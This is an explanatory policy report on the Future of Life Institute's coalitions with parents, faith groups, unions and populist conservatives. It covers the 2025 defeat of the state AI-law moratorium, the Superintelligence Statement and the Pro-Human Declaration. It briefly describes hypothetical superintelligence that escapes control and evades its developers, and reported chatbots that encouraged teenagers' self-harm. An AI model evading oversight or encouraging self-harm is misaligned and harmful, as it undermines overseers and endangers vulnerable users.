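# The Future of Life Institute's cross-ideological coalitions on AI risk

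## What is the Future of Life Institute, and how does it work with groups outside the AI field?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a US-based nonprofit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who now chairs the board, and Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who is its president and chief executive. Another co-founder, Victoria Krakovna, coordinated the volunteers who ran it at first, according to FLI's *About us* page. By March 2026, FLI had more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe, according to its press release *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

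FLI is a charity under US tax law, a 501(c)(3) organization, so it may argue about issues and do a limited amount of lobbying on bills, but it may not support or oppose candidates. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, points out that for the 2026 midterm elections FLI could spend up to $8 million on "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign about AI that started in five states, but could not tell anyone whom to vote for.

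FLI is mainly concerned with existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. It worries most about superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. AI companies more often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that can do any task at least as well as a human expert. FLI's worry is that a system better than people at planning, persuasion and research might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that nobody would be able to correct it or switch it off. The field that works on this problem is usually called "AI safety".

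### Why FLI turned to the public

For most of its first decade, FLI talked to the people who build AI. In 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar, California, where more than 100 researchers and technology figures drew up 23 principles for AI research. Nguyen recalls that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and representatives of Google, Intel and Apple endorsed them. Working with company leaders is sensible if they share FLI's fears and will keep a promise they made in front of their peers.

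FLI had the same hope for its March 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it (Aguirre, 2024, *The Pause Letter*), though FLI had to tighten its checks after someone added false names to an early version of the list. The letter (*FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*) also called for new regulators, an auditing and certification system, and liability for harm that AI causes. No laboratory paused. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, because executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

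Researchers who study the present harms of AI disliked the letter for a different reason. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two of their co-authors on a well-known 2021 critique of language models replied within days. They said it focused on imagined future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Bender still holds this view. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a podcast episode about a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held with Tegmark, Bender and Hanna (2026) treat the event as a stage in Sanders's "descent into doomerism". But FLI's language has moved somewhat towards these critics. In its preamble for a January 2026 meeting, which appears in *Keep The Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), FLI warns of power concentrating in "unaccountable institutions and their machines" and of damage to childhood and family,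 and does not mention extinction in the opening lines.

Aguirre explains the change mostly in terms of power. He told Nguyen that FLI's former colleagues now run large corporations that are racing one another to AGI. He said that only the US government, apart from the mass of humanity, could have restrained them, and that under President Trump it supports them instead. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures program, had also concluded from years of conferences that when companies attend, their size and money make their view dominant. So when FLI brought about 90 people to New Orleans in January 2026 for the meeting that produced the Pro-Human Declaration, it deliberately invited nobody from the industry.

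FLI also argues from fairness. In its call for up to $5 million in "stakeholder" grants, which Granted AI reproduces, FLI says that decisions about AI need the participation of the people they affect. FLI was already holding interfaith workshops in 2024, so this idea was not new in 2025. The argument about power probably explains the timing better.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how wealthy technology donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. (Many of these donors come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour.) But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships.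 Anyone who wants mass support for restraining superintelligence therefore has to start with a different concern.

### Child-safety groups

Companion chatbots are programs that play the part of a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) reports that Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after he became romantically obsessed with one. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, say that a chatbot guided him to the decision to end his life. They were still campaigning for legal protections in August 2026, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*.

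Several organizations founded or led by bereaved parents have joined FLI's coalition. The signatories on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include Parents RISE!, Garcia's Blessed Mother Family Foundation, and David's Legacy Foundation, which began as a campaign against cyberbullying. These groups want companies to stop building products that manipulate children's emotions and want someone held accountable when a child is hurt.

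The overall harm from chatbots is less clear than these cases suggest. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users*, covers a paper that links extensive use to severe outcomes, including suicide. The link could run in either direction, since people who are already lonely or unwell may use chatbots more. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from a think tank that is wary of tech regulation, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills. Ambrose thinks many of them copy methods that already failed on social media, such as age checks and blanket bans, but still wants targeted safeguards and better parental controls, so the disagreement is mostly about how to protect children.

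FLI and the parents agree that companies release systems before they know what those systems do to people, and that nobody makes them check. This is the parents' whole complaint, but FLI also sees it as a small-scale version of what it fears from superintelligence. In March 2026, FLI's press office announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed Florida's agencies to work with the institute on a training curriculum for crisis counselors and a statewide form for reporting harm from companion apps. This work doesn't slow the race to superintelligence, because a company could make its chatbot entirely safe for teenagers and carry on with that race as before.

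### Religious leaders

FLI's religious outreach is the best documented of its outreach programs and has the most publicly visible funding. FLI's *Our people* page lists Brian Boyd as U.S. Faith Liaison and William Jones as the leader of its work with religions. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* justifies this work on the grounds that about 84% of the world's people follow a traditional religion, but hardly any of their views reach the discussions where people decide the course of AI.

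In the Adventist Church's *God, Humanity and AI*, Jones argues that the pursuit of AGI rests on transhumanism, the view that human nature has no special status and that we ought to improve on it with technology. He counters with the doctrine that God made human beings in his own image, asking, "If we reject imago Dei, why prioritise humans at all?" Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, calls the same doctrine a foundational conviction in an essay that TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026) excerpts. Believers who hold this doctrine can object to replacing people with machines without having a view on whether the machines will escape control. They can therefore join FLI in opposing superintelligence without accepting its forecasts.

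FLI's evangelical contacts show that such an alliance can be useful but partial. In May 2025 the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump in favor of powerful AI tools but against "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that FLI representatives passed the letter to journalists, and FLI hosts it on its own web domain (Future of Life Institute, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025). In the same letter, the signatories told Trump that America must win the AI race and that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down. FLI had asked for such a slowdown two years earlier. The overlap was one sentence about uncontrollable machines, which FLI later quoted to grant applicants as a model.

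At the Vatican in October 2024, Tegmark asked the Catholic Church for "clear moral leadership", Catholic News Service reported. He cited human cloning as a precedent, saying that the Church had opposed it and countries had outlawed it even though there was money to be made from it. In September 2025 he took part in a Vatican workshop that sent Pope Leo XIV an appeal for "moral red lines", including a ban on superintelligence. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a small interfaith gathering that FLI's religion team later held in Washington to discuss Leo's first encyclical, which was devoted to AI.

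FLI supports Organized Intelligence, a project among Latter-day Saints. It has recommended a $174,000 grant, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026). Jones gave the welcome remarks at the project's November 2025 meeting in Salt Lake City, where a member of the church's Quorum of the Twelve Apostles also spoke. FLI's Jewish contacts appear more limited. It has published a guest essay on Jewish AI ethics by David Zvi Kalman, included Jewish participants in two 2024 workshops, and funded a Reform Jewish project to inform rabbis about AI.

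That last grant came from a program for religious groups worth up to $1.5 million, with awards of $30,000 to $300,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges posed by the AGI race* lists 16 winners, including an evangelical website, Islamic scholars in the Middle East and North Africa, and a network of about 350 churches. Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying or on candidates, and they must name "red lines" that AI must not cross. Each group chooses its own, but the call offers examples and refers applicants to FLI's position on AI "to assess alignment". A grantee's later declaration against uncontrollable AI is therefore weak evidence of what that religion's members would have said unprompted.

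There is better evidence that the concern itself is real. Leo chose his papal name partly with AI in mind. Chow also describes the Faith Family Technology network, a weekly meeting of policy writers, academics and religious leaders, whose working group shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions. Chow does not mention FLI when describing the network. AI companies have begun to court the same people. Anthropic, for example, consulted religious leaders on the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Boyd told the Arab Times (2026) that such efforts were partly public relations.

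### Labor unions

Unions come to AI out of concern for jobs. FLI employs a "Labor Outreach and Coalition Builder", Wes McEnany, and its warnings about a "race to replace" humans suit workers who expect AI to take their jobs. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". She said the union alone might have moved lawmakers on child safety, but only so far, and that lawmakers get nervous when other unions, churches and some political opponents make the same demand. The coalition's membership lists should be read with some care, because FLI at first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had signed the declaration. The signatory was actually the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

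### The populist right

The populist right is the part of the American right that distrusts large technology companies as well as government elites. Its best-known voice on AI is Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House who hosts the podcast *War Room*. The show was a major opponent of the moratorium, the 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. (The general term for federal law overriding state law is preemption.)

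Bannon's reasons are about who holds power. At the Pro-Human Assembly, which FLI organized in Washington in September 2026, he said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He also wants to cut China off from American chips and technology, and he put this ahead of regulation at home. Sanders, on the same stage, asked for a treaty with China.

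Glenn Beck, the radio host and founder of Blaze Media, is closer to FLI's own position. He has warned for years about AI taking over, and he objects on religious grounds to technologists who think they are creating God. Beck had already signed FLI's petition for a ban on superintelligence when he discussed it with Tegmark on his program in 2025, and he urged his audience to sign it too: "This is the end of humanity if we lose control of our technology." Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025) shows how Tegmark adapts to a conservative audience. He used the cloning precedent again, but he also called the supposed inevitability of superintelligence a "psy-op" and the lack of safety standards for AI "corporate welfare". In June of that year, he had given a long interview to Epoch TV, another conservative outlet (*Max Tegmark*, 2025).

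FLI is linked to Bannon's circle partly through Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent. Tegmark invited him first to a trial meeting in Manhattan and then to the larger one in New Orleans. Allen was a senior fellow at Humans First, a separate campaign group, when he spoke to Nguyen. He was surprised by how fast people agreed in New Orleans, but he told the group he doubted that money or "social engineering" could create a movement.

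### One demand, several reasons

A state could require companies to test any chatbot they offer to minors and show a regulator the results before release. Tegmark made the general case for such rules on Beck's program. He said drug companies sold what they liked until thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects and governments stepped in. US law had in fact required safety evidence for new drugs since 1938, and thalidomide led Congress to tighten it. The comparison still works because AI companies face no equivalent of drug approval.

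A bereaved parent would support this rule because a test might catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Pastor Michael Grayston of Texas, whom Chow interviewed, fears that teenagers will confide in an AI "friend" and withdraw from real ones, so he would want the test to cover isolation too. Weingarten's union already has guardrails for AI in schools and would presumably like them to have legal force. Bannon would like the rule because it makes oligarchs ask permission. FLI would get a regulator with the power to hold back a product, which is roughly what it asked for in its 2023 letter. Such a regulator could one day demand proof that a far more capable system will stay under human control. Members of this group can support the rule without accepting each other's reasons, as long as they each prefer it to having no rule.

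Testing how a chatbot talks to a distressed 14-year-old reveals almost nothing about whether a more advanced model could evade its developers. FLI would have to secure the second kind of test separately, perhaps after the parents had got what they wanted. Isolation builds up over months, so a test before release could easily miss it. The partners may also disagree about who should act. Ambrose warns that different rules in every state would burden companies without protecting children, which is an argument for a single national standard. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bannon thinks Congress is too slow to provide one and wants the president to act alone.

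## How did the coalition fight the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and how much did FLI matter?

The moratorium was a provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 940-page tax and spending bill that President Trump wanted Congress to finish by July 4, 2025. MacKenzie, in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, quotes the House text. For ten years, states and localities could not have enforced "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", apart from a handful of exemptions. (MacKenzie speaks for Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, a policy group that became one of the main organizers against the provision.)

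Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, points out that the ban covered existing laws as well as new ones. States could have kept laws that "facilitate" AI, but the definitions were loose enough to include almost any computational tool. The House text exempted criminal laws, but Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, left that exemption out of his version. Alvarez thinks that without it, states could have lost laws like Utah's, which covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

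Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium in 2024. Cruz suggested it at a Senate hearing, a House committee added it to the budget bill, and the House passed the bill in May 2025. Few people noticed the provision. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and said on June 3 that she would have voted against it if she had known the provision was there.

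### The case for the moratorium

Supporters wanted to pause state laws so that Congress would have time to write one national standard. In a letter to Senate leaders, Alliance for the Future (2025) warned that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in the states and that developers would face conflicting rules in every jurisdiction. Supporters' other argument concerned China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, both backed the provision, and Ryan Fournier of Students for Trump said it would stop "blue states" from handing the future to Communist China, according to Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). American Edge, a Meta-funded lobbying group, told reporters it was spending seven figures on advertisements in support, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for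 a Decade*. The industry was divided, however, with Anthropic lobbying against the moratorium and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacking it in the New York Times.

The worry about fifty different sets of state rules is partly justified, because a company usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everybody. But the moratorium contained no national standard. It would only have given Congress time to write one, and Congress had already spent years failing to pass a privacy law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, adds that Congress can override a state law whenever it likes, so it could have waited until a bad one caused trouble. The China argument depends on how much state laws slow developers, and in 2025 few of those laws had taken effect.

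### Letters, governors and broadband money

The opponents started with letters. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general warned that the ban would stop them protecting consumers. So did 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, led by Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat. More than 140 child-safety, consumer and other civil-society groups also wrote. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, told congressional leaders that they supported the rest of Trump's bill but not the moratorium. Their letter was probably the most awkward for Republican senators, who could not dismiss it as partisan. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, also objected.

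The Logos & Sofia coalition, a working group of faith leaders, argued that the moratorium would leave large technology companies in charge of AI and take from Americans "the power to pursue morally sound policy decisions", according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025).

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps provisions with no real connection to the budget out of such bills. Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to broadband grants. The Senate parliamentarian eventually accepted this, but Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how it backfired. Advocates warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the whole $42 billion federal broadband program, not just of the $500 million in new money, so even rural states that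 cared little about AI had a reason to object.

### The Cruz-Blackburn deal

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the moratorium's loudest Republican critic, partly because her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would shorten the ban from ten years to five and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of a creator's likeness.

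The exemption protected only laws that did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI systems, and a law written to restrain AI burdens those systems by design. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, published an analysis that same night arguing that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted. Advocacy groups spent Monday showing the analysis to Senate leaders, according to *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

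Bannon joined the fight on Monday morning. According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, called him at 8 a.m. to say that the compromise was worse than the original. Bannon gave Davis the first hour of his show, *War Room*. Davis later said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon also phoned Blackburn to tell her that his audience would back her if she walked away from the compromise, while Davis urged Trump's team to keep the president quiet.

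Blackburn withdrew that evening. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", then filed an amendment to delete it, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor. By Nguyen's count, this left the Senate tied at 50-50, which was not enough to pass the amendment. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then signed on to the amendment. Trump never made the public statement that the moratorium's supporters hoped for. At about 4 a.m. on July 1, senators voted 99-1 to strike the moratorium.

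The opposition was bipartisan, but it came within a vote or two of losing, and the final margin makes it look far stronger than it was. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes and often disagrees with, said that the real contest was very close and that Republican leaders wanted a 100-0 vote to reunite their party once the provision was lost. Mowshowitz believes him, and the count before Collins moved fits his account. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, also thinks the vote did not show that nearly all senators were against a ban on state AI laws. Tegmark nevertheless told TIME that the "overwhelming rejection" showed "massive bipartisan opposition to letting AI companies run amok."

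### What FLI did

On June 30, FLI was one of more than 130 organizations that signed a joint letter against the compromise. Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI headed the list of signatures. Randi Weingarten's teachers' union also signed.

FLI also released a video advertisement about federal preemption. Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer, told the Washington Post that a nail salon in the capital "would have more rules to follow than the AI companies" if the provision passed. Tegmark gave interviews, and FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, analyzed the industry's lobbying strategy in a talk in Singapore. The newsletter that lists these activities gives no figures for how many people saw the advertisement or how many senators' offices FLI lobbied.

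Other groups did more of the organizing. In *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, MacKenzie writes that ARI helped assemble the coalitions of 130 groups and 260 state lawmakers, gathered more than 25,000 petitions and held a press conference for Republican state legislators. MacKenzie works for ARI, but the Transparency Coalition's account of the lawmakers' letter, *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, also lists ARI as an organizer, along with Encode, Common Sense, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. It does not list FLI. Transformer credits "Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and others". When Nguyen asked what had happened, Van Beek said it had gone roughly the way Davis and Bannon described it and sent her a link to *War Room*.

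FLI was probably a minor participant in a campaign that other people ran. Without it, the June 30 letter would have had one less signature and the press would have had to quote other critics. The compromise would probably have passed if Blackburn had not backed out, and PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Cruz told the Senate it could have "passed easily" in that case. FLI may have done useful work in private meetings, but I'd need more evidence than a newsletter's list of interviews to give it much credit.

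It is harder to say who changed Blackburn's mind. LawAI's analysis, the advocates' letter and the calls from Bannon and Davis all reached the Senate within about 24 hours, so the timing doesn't show which mattered most. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved all the credit, but both men had an obvious interest in agreeing, and Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Blackburn cited "problems with the language", which suggests that LawAI's analysis influenced her, though a senator would be unlikely to say that a podcaster had talked her out of a deal. The letters from governors and attorneys general did not stop the compromise, but they may be the reason Cruz needed one.

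Trump's silence is just as hard to explain. Davis says he advised the president to stay neutral, while Cruz says Trump called the compromise "a terrific agreement" the night before the vote.

The arguments that won were also not FLI's main ones. Mowshowitz, who worries mostly about existential risk, noticed that hardly anyone mentioned it openly, though he presumes it had some influence in the background. Transformer concluded that "anti-tech groups" had won, rather than AI safety. Blackburn was willing to accept the moratorium as long as she thought it left protections for children and musicians in place, and Transformer guessed that a moratorium covering only state rules on extreme risks would have passed.

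### The next attempts

Republican leaders tried again within five months. In November 2025 they considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and Trump called for a single federal standard. Governors Sanders and Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley opposed the idea, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. The attempt failed, and in December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept such laws.

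An executive order cannot do what the moratorium would have done, because broad preemption needs an act of Congress. The federal government has to challenge state laws one at a time. Jung (2026), in WLF's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that as of June 2026, three months after the deadline, the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission had still not produced the documents the order required. The Justice Department, however, joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law in April, and within days a court blocked enforcement. Colorado's lawmakers then moved to replace the law with a narrower one.

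DeSantis responded to the order by insisting that Florida had "a right" to regulate AI, and he became FLI's most prominent Republican partner in state government. On March 6, 2026, Tegmark and his wife, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, appeared with him in Tallahassee. WLRN (2026) reported that Tegmark said a restaurant there could not sell a sandwich until an inspector had checked its kitchen. DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" had passed the state Senate but stalled in the House, whose Republican speaker preferred to leave AI to federal regulators.

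Three days later, FLI announced its counselor-training and harm-reporting projects with Florida. *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner* (Hardin, 2026) calls this the first formal partnership between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organization. State officials are to use the reports to inform later legislation. DeSantis could order both projects without the legislature. Because neither project regulates companies, federal preemption would be unlikely to affect them, but they also don't require companies to change anything. DeSantis brought his bill back for a special session in late April.

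In Congress, Blackburn became a sponsor of preemption herself. Her March 2026 draft would override state laws that conflict with it but let states protect people further, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*. Her position changed less than this suggests, because in 2025 she had said that Congress could not block the states "until" it passed protections of its own.

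The Great American AI Act is closer to the case Transformer had expected. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June 2026. For three years, it would override state laws aimed specifically at how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people deploy and use them. A state could presumably still restrict what a chatbot says to a 14-year-old, but could not require a developer to run safety tests while training a more powerful model. Bereaved parents would keep much of what they want from the states, but FLI would lose the state rules on development, which bear most directly on superintelligence.

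The opponents did not split along that line, at least at first. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*). They argued that laws on "development" include laws about training models on child abuse material or on people's private data, which gave child-safety and privacy groups a reason to keep opposing the clause. LawAI was more open to compromise. In its commentary, it opposed the draft as written but said that a similar bill, with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers, would be "an excellent first step".

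As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither a moratorium nor a national standard, and states are still writing and enforcing their own AI laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control but think the change could bring a federal standard. A bill to create one would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

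## What did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the other signatories agree to?

FLI published the Superintelligence Statement on October 22, 2025, less than four months after the Senate rejected the moratorium. The Statement is one sentence long and covers only superintelligence. Bannon and Prince Harry both signed it. Bannon also signed the Pro-Human Declaration, which FLI and its partners published in March 2026. It has 33 principles on subjects ranging from children's chatbots to criminal charges for executives.

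### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and until it also had "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 pause letter, which asked for six months, the Statement has no time limit. FLI's short introduction lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction, and a signatory could hold any of them.

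The Statement omits most of the details a law would need. FLI did not specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or who would declare a consensus. Public buy-in could mean a favorable poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress. The Statement names no agency to enforce the prohibition, and it contains no test a regulator could use to recognize an attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded. FLI's stated aim was to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose the rush to superintelligence, and vague wording serves that aim because more people can sign it.

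The range of signatories was unusual. The scientists included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. Five of the signatories were Nobel laureates. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The religious signatories included the evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Pope's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti. Bannon and Glenn Beck came from conservative media, and Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson came from business.

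News outlets reported different numbers of signatures at launch, most likely because the list was growing as they wrote. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* has the lowest figure, Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 people besides the famous names, and The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, soon counted over 50,000. The Statement's website now shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaigning group.

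### Did they all want the same thing?

Prince Harry's reason was that AI "should serve humanity, not replace it". Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements, which concerns consumer products more than superintelligence. These and other comments appear in FLI's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). FLI's website dates the announcement to March 2026, but it belongs to the October launch.

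The signatories also disagree about whether anyone could meet the conditions. Bengio spoke of how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to think research could end the prohibition. The actor Stephen Fry thinks that superintelligence "by definition" would be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, no scientific consensus on safety could be correct, and the prohibition would be permanent. Moore called superintelligence immoral as well as dangerous, and a proof of safety wouldn't answer the moral objection. He also repeated the phrase about uncontrollable machines from his May letter to Trump, which had asked that AI development not slow down. He could sign both because the Statement covers only superintelligence.

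FLI's announcement contains two views on whether the Statement is a ban. Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another signatory, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Bloomberg's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), called it a ban, while The Nation Thailand and the Center for AI Safety wrote of a moratorium.

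Russell has a point, since nobody describes drug approval as a ban on new medicines. But a drug company can run trials, send the results to a regulator and get an answer, whereas a company that wanted to build superintelligence would have nowhere to apply. The second condition fits his reading even less well, because a developer who had convinced scientists would still have to wait for the public to agree. "Conditional ban" is probably the fairest description.

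### What the October 2025 poll found

FLI released a poll alongside the Statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It first gave them a description of "superhuman AI" (systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks) that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", according to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

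The headline result was that 64% thought superhuman AI should not go ahead until it was proven safe, or should never go ahead. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher) splits that figure into 30% who said never and 34% who said only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Both groups would presumably support a prohibition today. But FLI's announcement described all 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, even though nearly half of them had said never.

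The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Tegmark turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by subtracting 5 from 100. His figure includes the undecided and people who were content to let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, whereas the poll supports a claim about only 64% of Americans.

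The 5% figure also depends on how the pollster asked the question. In another part of the survey, respondents rated several approaches separately and could support more than one. "Unrestricted development" was supported by 52% of people who work in AI and 39% of the respondents who knew least about what AI can do. The second group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone were almost 6% of everyone surveyed. Support for regulation was still much broader, with 73% in favor of slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed to strong regulation.

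Bryson Gillette sorted respondents into "not bought in", "ambiguous" and "bought in", terms close to the wording of the Statement's second condition. By that measure, public buy-in for superhuman AI was 16%. FLI has not said what percentage would be enough. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop such systems, respondents put international scientific organizations first and national government agencies a very close second.

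### How FLI and its partners wrote the Pro-Human Declaration

According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the Declaration over several in-person workshops, then met in New Orleans to ratify it. Nguyen reports that the guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who was there or who said it. Participants who have since talked publicly about the meeting include Joe Allen, FLI's Emilia Javorsky, and Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America. Weingarten helped draft the Declaration but could not attend.

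The meeting almost certainly took place in late January 2026, although Nguyen places it early in the month. The final text is dated January 26–28, and Ekō's petition page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dates FLI's document to January 28.

Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of the 90 attendees. That is high agreement for a group that mixed conservative academics with union representatives, though FLI had chosen the guests and left out the companies most likely to object. Allen compared the subject to poison in the water supply, which most people oppose whatever their party.

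The draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on the meeting's website is nearly identical to the published text. Either the earlier workshops had settled most of the wording or FLI updated the page afterwards. The main difference is that the draft lists "Capability Honesty", a duty on companies to describe their systems accurately, under two themes, so it has 34 entries and the final version has 33. That probably explains why Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), a news agency report, gives the number as 34. FLI and NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) both give 33, which matches a count of the final text.

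Signatories say only that they "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and the preamble about a "race to replace" humans is FLI's alone. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, said in a note attached to its endorsement that the provisions on liability and on keeping AI markets competitive would need more work before they became policy.

### What the 33 principles cover

| Theme | Principles | Main concern | A specific demand |
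| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | Superintelligence and control | No superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | Work and economic power | No government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | Children and relationships | Safety tests for chatbots before release |
| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | Privacy, freedom and the legal status of AI | No legal personhood for AI |
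| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | Liability | Criminal penalties for some executives |

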